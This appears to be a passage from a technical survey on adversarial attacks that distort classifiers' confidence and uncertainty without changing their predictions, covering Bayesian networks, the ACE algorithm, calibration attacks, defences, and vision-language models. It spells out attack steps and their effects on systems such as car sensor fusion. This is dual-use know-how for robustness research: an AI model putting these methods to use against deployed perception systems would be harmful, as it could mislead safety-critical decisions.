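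Their strongest attack, PGD+, used 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to lower the entropy, all within the original budget. It needed no correct labels because it started from the network's own prediction. With ten sampled networks per step, it took 800 passes per image, far fewer than the 4,500 that Ledda and colleagues used against dropout.

They also tested out-of-distribution images, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. No answer is correct for these images, so the attacker changed only the uncertainty, to make the classifier overconfident. The scoring was the same.

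| Method | Adversarial images (PGD+): MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Out-of-distribution images (PGD): MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60.2% | 41.3% | – | 47.2% | 45.1% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 15.3% |
| Variational, over weights | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Variational, over functions | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 15.2% | 15.2% |

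Without an attack, the out-of-distribution scores were between 75% and 84%. After an attacker perturbed only the unfamiliar images, dropout and both variational methods rejected nearly all the familiar images before the unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, these methods scored about 15%, close to the worst possible result.

Ordinary PGD, which only tries to change the label, was almost as effective as PGD+ in most of the adversarial tests. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector scored 22.9% against PGD and 19.7% against PGD+. The perturbation budgets are large enough to move an image well past the class boundary, where entropy is low again. FGSM takes a single step and usually does not get that far. The same detector scored 77.0% against FGSM, so testing only with FGSM would have made the detector appear to work.

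HMC is a partial exception. On MNIST it scored 60.2% against PGD+, still better than random rejection, and it did better than the approximate methods in every other test that included it. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, which is a little strong for the 60.2% score. Better inference seems to make the uncertainty harder to suppress, but not by enough to be useful, because accuracy on the attacked images was 0.6% and the out-of-distribution scores were below 50%.

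Their April 2024 paper also leaves open how a large network with a well-sampled posterior would behave, because they could run HMC only on a network with about 100,000 parameters. They did not test attackers without access to the posterior. Any later claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust would have to pass the checks they drew from earlier failures. These include attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, watching for gradients that drop to zero, and raising the perturbation budget until the network fails. They also recommend attacking both the uncertainty and the label.

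## Reversing a classifier's confidence ranking without changing its answers

Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout changed the predicted class, as did the attacks Feng and colleagues used to retest Bayesian networks on familiar images. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which changes the network's confidence but none of its predicted classes. The attacked classifier makes the same mistakes as before but is more confident in them than in its correct answers.

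*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv as the first to consider attacks on the uncertainty measure. But Galil and El-Yaniv cite an earlier attack on Dirichlet-based networks, the family that includes evidential networks, in the context of out-of-distribution detection. They claim to have the first algorithm that works against any of the common estimators, with or without access to the network.

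### The algorithm

ACE needs an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, its true label $y$, a confidence score $\kappa$ and a step size $\varepsilon$. With white-box access it works as follows:

1. Compute how each pixel affects the confidence in the predicted class $\hat{y}$, and keep only the signs: $\eta = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x, \hat{y}))$.
2. If the prediction is correct, lower the confidence by moving to $x' = x - \varepsilon\eta$. If it is wrong, raise the confidence by moving to $x' = x + \varepsilon\eta$.
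3. Run $x'$ through the network. If the predicted class is still $\hat{y}$, return $x'$.
4. If the class has changed, halve $\varepsilon$ and go back to step 2, starting again from the original image.
5. After 15 failed attempts, return the original image.

The attack computes one gradient per image and then runs at most 15 ordinary forward passes. Galil and El-Yaniv chose the halving and the limit of 15 arbitrarily, without tuning them.

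Suppose a classifier gets three images right, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one wrong, with a score of 0.5. If ACE lowers the three correct scores by 0.25 each and raises the wrong one by 0.2, the new scores are 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.7. Accuracy is still 75%, but the misclassified image now has the highest score, and AURC, the average error rate over all confidence thresholds, rises from 0.06 to 0.52.

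### Why it needs a smaller perturbation than a label attack

When the confidence score is the softmax score and the prediction is correct, step 2 is identical to FGSM. The usual classification loss is $-\log p_y$, so the direction that lowers the probability $p_y$ fastest also raises the loss fastest. Steps 3 and 4 differ from FGSM by pulling the image back if it has crossed the class boundary, which a label attack has to cross. ACE worsens the confidence ranking as soon as one wrong answer scores above one right answer, which only requires the two images' scores to change relative to each other.

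For a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, Galil and El-Yaniv report that ACE ended up using a step size, or "effective ε", of 0.000422 when the nominal $\varepsilon$ was 0.0005. If that is an average over all images, between 16% and 31% of them must have changed class at the full step, because ACE at least halves the step whenever the class changes. A one-step label attack at the full step would thus have failed on more than two thirds of the images. With the same starting step, ACE already left the network's confidence ranking worse than random.

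With many classes, confidence can also fall well below 0.5, the two-class minimum, before the prediction changes. On ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, the top score can be almost as low as 0.001. Galil and El-Yaniv illustrate their attack with a photograph of a tank and one of binoculars that the network mistakes for a tank. According to Patel's seminar report on the paper, the attack lowered the network's confidence in the "tank" label from 0.94 to 0.036 for the real tank and raised it from 0.1 to 0.91 for the binoculars, and the network still classified both as tanks.

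### True labels and substitutes for them

Step 2 requires the attacker to know whether the prediction is correct, because lowering every score by the same amount would leave AURC unchanged. Galil and El-Yaniv regard this requirement as a weakness for large-scale attacks, since someone has to label every image, and suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. They also describe an attacker who does not care whether predictions are correct, such as one who wants a lender's model to give high confidence to every loan approval and low confidence to every refusal.

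Needing to know the correct label is less of an obstacle when the attacker targets a single scene. For example, someone who alters a car's camera image of a pedestrian probably knows that it shows a pedestrian.

An attacker needs no labels to distort the level of confidence rather than its order. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tested four variants of ACE on an ImageNet ResNet50. Each raised or lowered the network's confidence in either the true or the predicted class without changing the prediction. The table gives the calibration error at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. The error was 3.70% before the attack.

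| Attack | Needs the true label | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence in the true class | yes | 47.23% |
| Lower confidence in the predicted class | no | 25.17% |
| Raise confidence in the predicted class | no | 23.72% |
| Raise confidence in the true class | yes | 1.06% |

The first variant comes closest to ACE. It makes correct answers look doubtful and, when the answer is wrong, lowers the probability of the correct class, which tends to raise that of the wrong answer. Without labels, the damage is about half as large but still severe. The 23.72% is roughly what a ResNet50 would show if all its scores were close to 1, since the ResNet50 that Galil and El-Yaniv tested misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet images.

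The second variant would be enough to shift a fused decision from the camera towards the lidar.

### White-box results for single networks and ensembles

Galil and El-Yaniv tested pretrained ImageNet classifiers on the 50,000 validation images. An ensemble's confidence is the average softmax score of its members. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for a single ResNet50 and for ensembles of ResNet50s.

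| Network | Clean | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random ranking | Worst possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet50 | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 | 228 | 565 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 | 224 | 559 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 | 222 | 556 |

The last two columns follow from each network's error rate $e$, which is also the expected AURC of a random ranking. The worst possible ranking has an AURC of $e(1-\ln e)$.

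At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, the single network ranks its answers worse than chance, while all three ensembles still rank theirs better than chance, and the larger ensembles do best. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the ensembles lose most of this advantage. The ranking is 92% of the way from random to the worst possible for the single network and 86% of the way for the ensemble of ten.

Ensembles also take a larger perturbation to attack. At a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, the effective step was 0.0022 for the single network and 0.0033 for the ensemble of five. ACE halves the step only when the class changes, so the larger step means the ensemble's predictions flipped less easily. Its members respond differently to each pixel, so a single step cannot work equally well against all of them.

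The other four architectures behaved like the ResNet50. At $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ their AURCs were between 261 and 377, all worse than a random confidence ranking would give. EfficientNetB0 fared worst relative to its theoretical maximum, with an AURC of 553 out of a possible 558 at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. If a user had accepted only its 20% most confident predictions, almost all of them would have been wrong.

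Smaller images seem to be harder to attack. The AURC of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.5 to 16.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, still better than the 50 expected from a random ranking. It took $\varepsilon = 0.005$ to make the ranking worse than random, with an AURC of 175. This is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, in which the effect of a small change grows with the number of pixels. A 224×224 colour image has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image.

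ACE also changed the values of the scores, which AURC does not measure. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, rose from 0.317 to 0.696 for the ensemble of five at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and from 0.336 to 0.718 for the single ResNet50.

### Perturbations smaller than one grey level

Common image formats store each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to a value is therefore 1/255, or about 0.0039, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0005 is about an eighth of that. If an attacker added a perturbation this small to an 8-bit image and saved the result in the same format, every value would round back to the original.

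Galil and El-Yaniv do not say how they stored the perturbed images, and their algorithm has no rounding step. They almost certainly fed the unrounded values into the network, because rounding would have left AURC at or near its clean value for the two smaller step sizes, but AURC rose in every case.

The white-box advantage of ensembles is therefore largest at a step size that 8-bit storage would round to zero. The smallest change an attacker can make to every pixel of an 8-bit image is 0.0039, which is much closer to 0.005, where the ensemble of five scores 523 and the single network 555. Rounding would also change the results at 0.005. A step of 0.005 would shrink to one grey level, a step that ACE had halved to 0.0025 would grow to one grey level and might flip the class after all, and a step halved twice would round to zero.

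Rounding is probably not much of a defence, though. An attacker could change only one in every eight pixel values, by a full grey level. If the network is close to linear over such small changes, this would have about the same effect as changing every value by an eighth of a level, and a larger effect if the attacker picked the most influential pixels. Galil and El-Yaniv did not test this.

### Monte Carlo dropout

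For dropout, Galil and El-Yaniv used the predictive entropy over 10 or 30 passes as the uncertainty estimate and attacked it in two ways. The direct attack followed the gradient of the entropy. The indirect attack followed the gradient of the softmax score from one pass with dropout switched off. They scored both attacks with the entropy. The table gives AURC ×1000 for 30 passes.

| Network | Attack follows | Clean | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
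|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | entropy | 94.4 | 110.8 | 323.1 | 587.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | softmax score | 94.7 | 109.4 | 343.2 | 622.9 |
| VGG16 | entropy | 85.8 | 102.4 | 312.8 | 433.9 |
| VGG16 | softmax score | 86.0 | 100.7 | 333.7 | 502.9 |

A random ranking would have an AURC of about 282 for MobileNetV2 and 266 for VGG16, so dropout was worse than random from $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ on. It offered little protection compared with the softmax score of the same networks, which had AURCs of 377 and 362 at that step size. Ensembles improved on a single network much more than dropout did, although the comparison involves different architectures. Later attacks aimed at the disagreement among ensemble members or dropout passes produced the opposite ranking.

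The direct attack is slightly better at the smallest step size, and the indirect attack is better at the two larger ones. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the softmax score gives the attacker more direct control over the margin between the predicted class and its rivals. To see how this could happen, suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and its answer, the first class, is wrong. The attacker wants to lower the entropy, which starts at 1.01. A step along the gradient of the softmax score raises the first logit and lowers the other two. A step down the gradient of the entropy raises the first logit and also, more weakly, the second, because at this point the entropy falls fastest when the third class loses probability. The table shows the entropy after a step of equal length in each direction.

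| Length of the step, in logits | Entropy after following the entropy gradient | Entropy after following the softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

The entropy gradient works better for the short step but much worse for the long one, because it leaves the runner-up class with a probability of 0.24. The pattern is the same for ACE, although it has to change pixels rather than logits. An attack that took many small steps and recomputed the gradient each time would have less of this problem.

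The position of the dropout layers also helps the indirect attack. Galil and El-Yaniv do not say where these layers are, but in the standard designs MobileNetV2 has a single dropout layer just before its last layer, and VGG16 has two among the fully connected layers at its end. The passes share everything before the first dropout layer, including all the convolutional layers. A perturbation that pushes the shared features towards one class will therefore affect every pass in much the same way. Networks with dropout throughout might behave differently.

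VGG16 with 10 passes is an exception to the pattern. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$ the direct attack reached 521 and the indirect one only 408. The indirect attack is computed without dropout, so it should not depend on the number of passes, yet it reached 503 with 30 passes. Galil and El-Yaniv report no error bars and there is one run per setting, so it is hard to say how much of this variation is noise.

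They also used the predictive variance over 10 passes as the uncertainty estimate. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the indirect attack again did more harm than attacking the variance directly, raising MobileNetV2's AURC from 120 to 624, compared with 453 for the direct attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the indirect attack raised it only to 445. ACE takes its whole step along one gradient, which becomes unreliable when the step is long.

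### SelectiveNet

SelectiveNet has an additional output, the selector head, which learns which inputs to reject. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two such networks on CIFAR-10. The one built on a ResNet18 accepted 64.8% of the test images and misclassified 0.12% of those. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the error rate among the accepted images rose to 7.47% when ACE used the gradient of the selector's output, and to 7.96% when it used the gradient of the softmax score.

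The second figure is close to its maximum. The network misclassifies 5.17% of all images, so if it accepted all of them, they would make up 7.98% of the accepted images. For the VGG16 version, the figure is 8.29%, against a maximum of 8.30%. Learning to reject inputs during training gave no protection, even against an attack that did not target the selector.

### Attacks through substitute networks

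A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient in step 1, so Galil and El-Yaniv replaced it with the gradient of an ensemble of other networks. They queried the attacked network only for its predicted class, once for the original image and once per attempt, or at most 16 times per image. The table gives AURC ×1000.

| Attacked network | Substitutes | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random ranking |
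|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet50 | ResNet50s | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 240 |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet50s | other ResNet50s | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 381.0 | 224 |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet50s | EfficientNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG | 63.8 | 74.6 | 182.1 | 290.8 | 224 |
| Single EfficientNetB0 | ResNet50s | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 223 |
| Single MobileNetV2 | ResNet50s | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 282 |

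The attack works much better when the substitute model has the same architecture as the target. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, attacks using substitutes with the same architecture made the ensemble's confidence ranking worse than random, while those using a different architecture left it somewhat better than random. Many systems use a well-known pretrained network, so an attacker may be able to guess the architecture.

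Here the ensemble has an advantage at a step size large enough to survive rounding. With matching substitutes, its AURC at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ was 279, compared with 437 for the single ResNet50. Part of the gap may come from the substitutes, since Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the single network with ten ResNet50s and the ensemble with another ensemble of the same size. Even so, an ensemble seems to help more when a system's weights are secret than when they are public.

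Dropout also did slightly better in this setting. MobileNetV2 with 30 passes reached 213 at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and 275 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, just below its random level of 282. Using 10 passes instead of 30 made no difference.

The largest step sometimes did less harm than a smaller one. For VGG16, a system that accepted more than 60% of the predictions would have made more errors at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ than at 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv expected an iterative version of ACE to fix this and use more of the allowed budget.

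### An adversarially trained network

Adversarial training means training on attacked images. Galil and El-Yaniv compared an ordinary EfficientNetB0 with one trained using AdvProp, a form of adversarial training designed to improve recognition.

| EfficientNetB0 | Clean | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 81.0 | 291.5 | 553.3 |
| AdvProp | 73.4 | 78.5 | 144.7 | 569.9 |

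AdvProp halved the AURC at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, about as much as an ensemble of five did for the ResNet50, and failed only at the larger step. The black-box attack gave a similar result, with 127 against 185 at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and almost no difference at 0.05. These results are evidence against their conclusion that adversarial training brings no significant gain. They are also evidence against the suggested explanation, that adversarial training concentrates on examples that cross the class boundary, which need a relatively large $\varepsilon$, and so does not prepare the network for smaller perturbations.

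AdvProp is also a weak test of adversarial training in general. Emde and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet50 with their strongest ACE variant at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. Its calibration error rose only from 9.03% to 13.54%, while an ordinary ResNet50's rose from 3.70% to 47.23%. Raising the adversarially trained network's confidence in its predicted class reduced the error to 0.91%, which suggests it had been underconfident.

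However, calibration error is a poor measure of how well a network's confidence ranks its answers, and that ranking can be poor even when the answers are robust. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) points out that adversarial training minimises the worst-case classification loss and has no term that protects the uncertainty estimate, so robust accuracy can improve while the uncertainty ranking gets worse.

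### ACE on vision-language models

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) adopted ACE's constraint that the predicted label must not change. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, extended it to models that answer questions about images in free text, requiring the whole answer to stay identical, character for character. They also addressed two of the weaknesses in the original experiments by using an iterative attack and storing the perturbed images in 8 bits.

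The experiments covered four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. PGD adjusted each image to lower the model's confidence when its answer was correct and raise it when the answer was wrong. It kept only images for which every token of the answer still scored higher than the next-best token by a fixed margin. The model then answered again from the saved image, and the case was discarded if the answer changed, which happened for at most 1.3% of the questions in any test.

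For each model and question set, they attacked seven confidence measures, including the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They scored each measure by its AUC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The median AUC was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and at most 0.09 afterwards. Of the 84 combinations of measure, model and question set, 83 were worse than chance after the attack. The exception scored 0.520, which is not reliably different from guessing.

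Khanmohammadi and colleagues also built a version of the attack that needs no true labels. It treats the model's own confidence as a sign of correctness, lowering confidence in answers the model is sure of and raising it in answers the model doubts. They could test this fairly on only two of the seven measures, where the AUC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. The attack works because the model's original confidence is informative, so an attacker without labels can reverse a better estimate more accurately.

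To measure the practical harm, one experiment simulated a system that accepts an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, set so that the system accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When the attack targeted this system directly, the answers the system accepted were less accurate than the full set of answers, for all twelve combinations of model and question set. This result accounts for each model's normal error rate.

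The attack is hard to carry out without access to the model. Perturbations built for one model transferred poorly to others, whereas ACE succeeded with matching ResNet50s. A separate model that judged whether the answer was correct had an average AUC of 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images built to fool only the answering model. The average AUC fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the second model's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had its gradients. Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 50 cut the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack estimates that combine several passes, so we cannot tell from their results whether an ensemble would keep its black-box advantage against an iterative attack.

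## Attacks on calibrated softmax scores

A car that compares confidence scores from its camera and lidar needs a given score to mean the same thing for both. Calibration achieves this on ordinary inputs, and Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest method, was often the most effective. However, temperature scaling does not make the scores harder to attack, and it can make one kind of attack easier.

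### How a perturbation passes through temperature scaling

Because temperature scaling divides every logit by the same $T$, fitted on clean images, a perturbation that widens the gap between two logits by 8 widens the scaled gap by $8/T$. With two classes, only this gap matters. If $m$ is the margin by which the predicted class leads, its score is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

| Margin | Score without scaling | Score with $T = 2$ |
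|---|---|---|
| 2 (clean image) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 10 (overconfidence attack) | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 0 (underconfidence attack) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the overconfidence attack, the scaled network's confidence is still close to 1. The attacker does not need to know the temperature $T$, because the gradient of the score is the gradient of the margin multiplied by a positive number. A single signed step, as in FGSM or ACE, therefore produces the same perturbed image with or without scaling.

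The temperature affects how far the attacker must move the margin to cross a fixed threshold. Suppose the camera's margin is 2 and the car follows the lidar whenever the camera's score drops below 0.6. Without scaling, the margin has to fall by 1.59. With $T = 2$, a fall of 1.19 is enough. To push the score above 0.9, the margin has to rise by 0.20 without scaling and by 2.39 with it. A temperature above 1, which corrects an overconfident network, therefore makes the camera's score harder to raise and easier to lower.

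With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs has the higher score, so it leaves AURC unchanged. With more classes it can, because the score also depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. Take four classes, image A with logits (1, 0, −10, −10) and image B with logits (2.5, 0, 0, 0). Without scaling, B has the higher score, 0.80 against 0.73. With $T = 2$, A has the higher score, 0.62 against 0.54, because the higher temperature moves more probability to the other three classes for B than for A. Such changes may slightly improve or worsen the ranking of clean images. Scaling does not stop an attacker, who can compute gradients through the scaled softmax as easily as through the original.

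*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) claims that a high temperature brings "enormous robustness", but it applies the temperature during training, so the network learns different logits. The claim also covers only untargeted gradient-based attacks. Poor gradients could produce the same result, as the double softmax did in the Bayesian experiments, so the claim needs testing with gradient-free attacks.

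### What expected calibration error misses

Most experiments on calibration under attack report the expected calibration error, which can be low even when the scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a network that is right 88% of the time and gives every image a score of 0.88 has an expected calibration error of zero.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. Suppose half the images with a score of 0.7 are daytime scenes that the network always gets right, and the other half are night scenes that it gets right 40% of the time. The bin's accuracy is 70% and its gap is zero, although the score is 0.3 too low for the daytime scenes and 0.3 too high for the night scenes. The measured calibration error also depends on the number of bins.

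The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error avoids bins. It sorts the $N$ predictions by confidence and takes the largest gap between the running total of correct answers and the running total of confidence:

$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_i \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{i} \big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j] - \hat{p}_j\big) \right|$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted class, $y_j$ is the true class and $\hat{p}_j$ is the score. When $i = N$, the sum is accuracy minus average confidence, so the KS error is at least the absolute value of this difference.

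### Four calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Stephen Obadinma, Xiaodan Zhu and Hongyu Guo tested four ways of distorting a classifier's confidence while keeping its predicted class $k$:

- The underconfidence attack minimises $p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j$, the lead of the top class over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack minimises $1 - p_k$.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, as ACE does, so it needs the true labels.
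- The random confidence attack draws a target score for each image and pushes the confidence towards it.

For a classifier with $K$ classes and accuracy $q$, the worst outcome puts every wrong answer at a confidence of 1 and every correct one at $1/K$. The expected calibration error is then

$$q\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

Their black-box version uses Square Attack, which changes square patches at random positions and queries the network for its probabilities. It keeps a change only if the confidence moves in the intended direction and the class stays the same. The attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations per image. The white-box version takes ten steps of PGD. Full PGD steps often flipped the class, so Obadinma and colleagues randomly discarded part of each update.

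The attacked models were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which uses attention instead of convolution. The images came from CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 classes) and a collection of German traffic signs, all resized to 224×224. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.05, or about 13/255. The table gives the expected calibration error on 500 test images per dataset, averaged over three training runs.

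| Network and data | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Random | Maximum | Maximum, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.558 | 0.606 | 0.187 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.375 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.226 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.549 | 0.616 | 0.260 |
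| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.364 | 0.415 | 0.488 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.454 | 0.519 | 0.302 |

The maximum miscalibration attack took a median of 42 to 287 queries per image, depending on the dataset and network. Larger networks generally took more queries but ended up about as badly calibrated. With an $L_2$ budget of 5, about a quarter of the length that the $L_\infty$ budget allows on these images, the attack still raised the ResNet-50's error to 0.496 on CIFAR-100, but only to 0.143 on Caltech-101.

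In five of the six rows, the gradient-based attack did less damage than the gradient-free one. This reflects the ten discounted PGD steps more than the value of gradients, since a white-box attacker can always run Square Attack too.

The overconfidence column shows what the metric misses. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised the ViT's average confidence from 0.882 to 0.974, and its calibration error fell because the network is right 93.5% of the time and had been underconfident. Any wrong answers whose confidence the attack pushed close to 1 are too few to noticeably change the average, but each could override a correct lidar reading.

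### Why the scores stopped near one half

None of the attacks came close to the theoretical maximum of 0.99 on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of iterations, but the underconfidence objective is a more likely cause, because it cannot improve further once the top two classes tie at a score of about 0.5 each. If every correct answer ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the ResNet-50's error on CIFAR-100 would be 0.56. The measured error of 0.606 is already slightly higher, and it levelled off at around 500 iterations.

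Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, criticised the same objective when they adapted these attacks to graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts in a payment system, and the attacker adds or removes connections between nodes. To lower confidence, they minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output and a uniform distribution. This divergence keeps falling until every class has a probability of $1/K$.

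Changing a single connection can flip a node's predicted class, so their method favours changes that should keep the class, tries to restore it if it flips, and explores several sets of changes in parallel. They tested it against five calibration methods on four datasets, and report a substantial rise in calibration error with accuracy intact. They also argue that more accurate models, and models trained on more classes, are more vulnerable. A simple calculation supports this: if every score falls to $1/K$, the calibration error is $q - 1/K$, which grows with both the accuracy $q$ and the number of classes $K$.

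### Lowering a score is cheaper than raising it

Obadinma and colleagues also compared lowering and raising a score from the same starting point. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, lowering a score of about 0.8 by ten percentage points took 6.5 queries on average, and raising it by ten took 9.8. From about 0.9, lowering it took 8.5 queries and raising it took 36.5.

Much of the difference comes from the shape of the softmax function. With two classes, moving the score from 0.8 to 0.7 requires changing the margin by 0.54, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 requires 0.81, or 1.5 times as much. The query counts have the same ratio. The ViT had a wider gap than this explains, with 20 queries to lower a score of 0.9 and 884 to raise it. It is therefore easier for an attacker to make the car ignore its camera than to make the camera override the lidar.

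### Transfer and detection

Underconfidence perturbations built on the ViT partly transferred to the ResNet-50, lowering its average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.780 with Square Attack and to 0.729 with PGD.

An ensemble that averaged the two networks' outputs stayed fairly well calibrated under attack but lost much of its accuracy. The PGD perturbations, again built on the ViT, cut its average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, while its expected calibration error rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. Its KS error was 0.014, so its accuracy must have been within about 0.014 of its average confidence, at roughly 0.64, compared with more than 0.9 before. The perturbations preserved the ViT's answers but evidently flipped many of the ensemble's. Because the ensemble's confidence fell along with its accuracy, a fusion system would have been right to trust it less, which may be all the attacker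 wants.

Detectors for adversarial images also did worse on these attacks than on label attacks. On CIFAR-100, a detector that analyses the frequency spectrum of the input image had an AUC of 1.00 against the ordinary Square Attack, but only 0.71 against the underconfidence version and 0.52 against the overconfidence version. On traffic signs, the same detector still had an AUC of at least 0.95 against the white-box attacks.

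### Recalibration and other defences

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. The table gives the ResNet-50's expected calibration error.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after | Caltech-101, after | Traffic signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
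| A separate temperature for each image | 0.068 | 0.617 | 0.319 | 0.468 |
| Spline recalibration | 0.020 | 0.681 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial training with calibration attacks | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Misleading outputs (AAA) | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling left the attacked ResNet-50 slightly worse calibrated than no defence, which fits the two-class example. The network was overconfident before the attack, with an average confidence of 0.916 and an accuracy of 0.881, so its fitted temperature was probably above 1 and lowered the attacked scores further. The ResNet-50 on Caltech-101 and all three ViTs had been underconfident, which calls for a temperature below 1. In those four cases, scaling reduced the calibration error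 after the attack by between 0.05 and 0.10. Most of the improvement probably comes from raising every score, since the attack mainly lowers scores.

A small model trained on clean, underconfident and overconfident examples uses each image's features to set a separate temperature for it. The model often failed to identify which attack had been used. Splines replace the single temperature with a flexible curve, which gave the lowest error on clean CIFAR-100 images and the highest after the attack. DCA and SAM, two training methods that improve calibration or generalisation on clean data, also made little difference.

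Training on calibration attacks protected the scores less than ordinary adversarial training did, but it kept more accuracy on CIFAR-100 (84.2% compared with 79.0%). AAA slightly alters the logits so that query-based attackers search in the wrong direction. This test did not include attackers who use a substitute network, who do not need those outputs.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed themselves, had the lowest error overall. It maps all the scores into the top three or four of 15 bins, so no score can fall below about 0.73. On a network that is right at least 88% of the time, this guarantees a small calibration error on correct answers, whatever the attacker does. But wrong answers also score at least 0.73, and the method largely preserves the order of the scores, which the attack has tried to reverse. In sensor fusion, it limits how far an attacker can reduce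 a good camera's influence, but it also prevents a bad camera from getting a very low score.

None of these defences comes with a guarantee, unlike the certified bounds that Emde and colleagues developed.

### Object detectors and vision-language models

An object detector scores each box it draws, and the system usually keeps only boxes that score above a threshold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured how often physical attacks, which change the scene itself, succeeded at different thresholds. Each test image contained one person, so success presumably meant that the detector failed to detect the person.

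| Detector | Lowest threshold | Attack success | Highest threshold | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.1 | 67.2% | 0.7 | 83.8% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 0.1 | 34.7% | 0.7 | 68.6% |
| Grounding DINO, small version | 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.4 | 81.2% |

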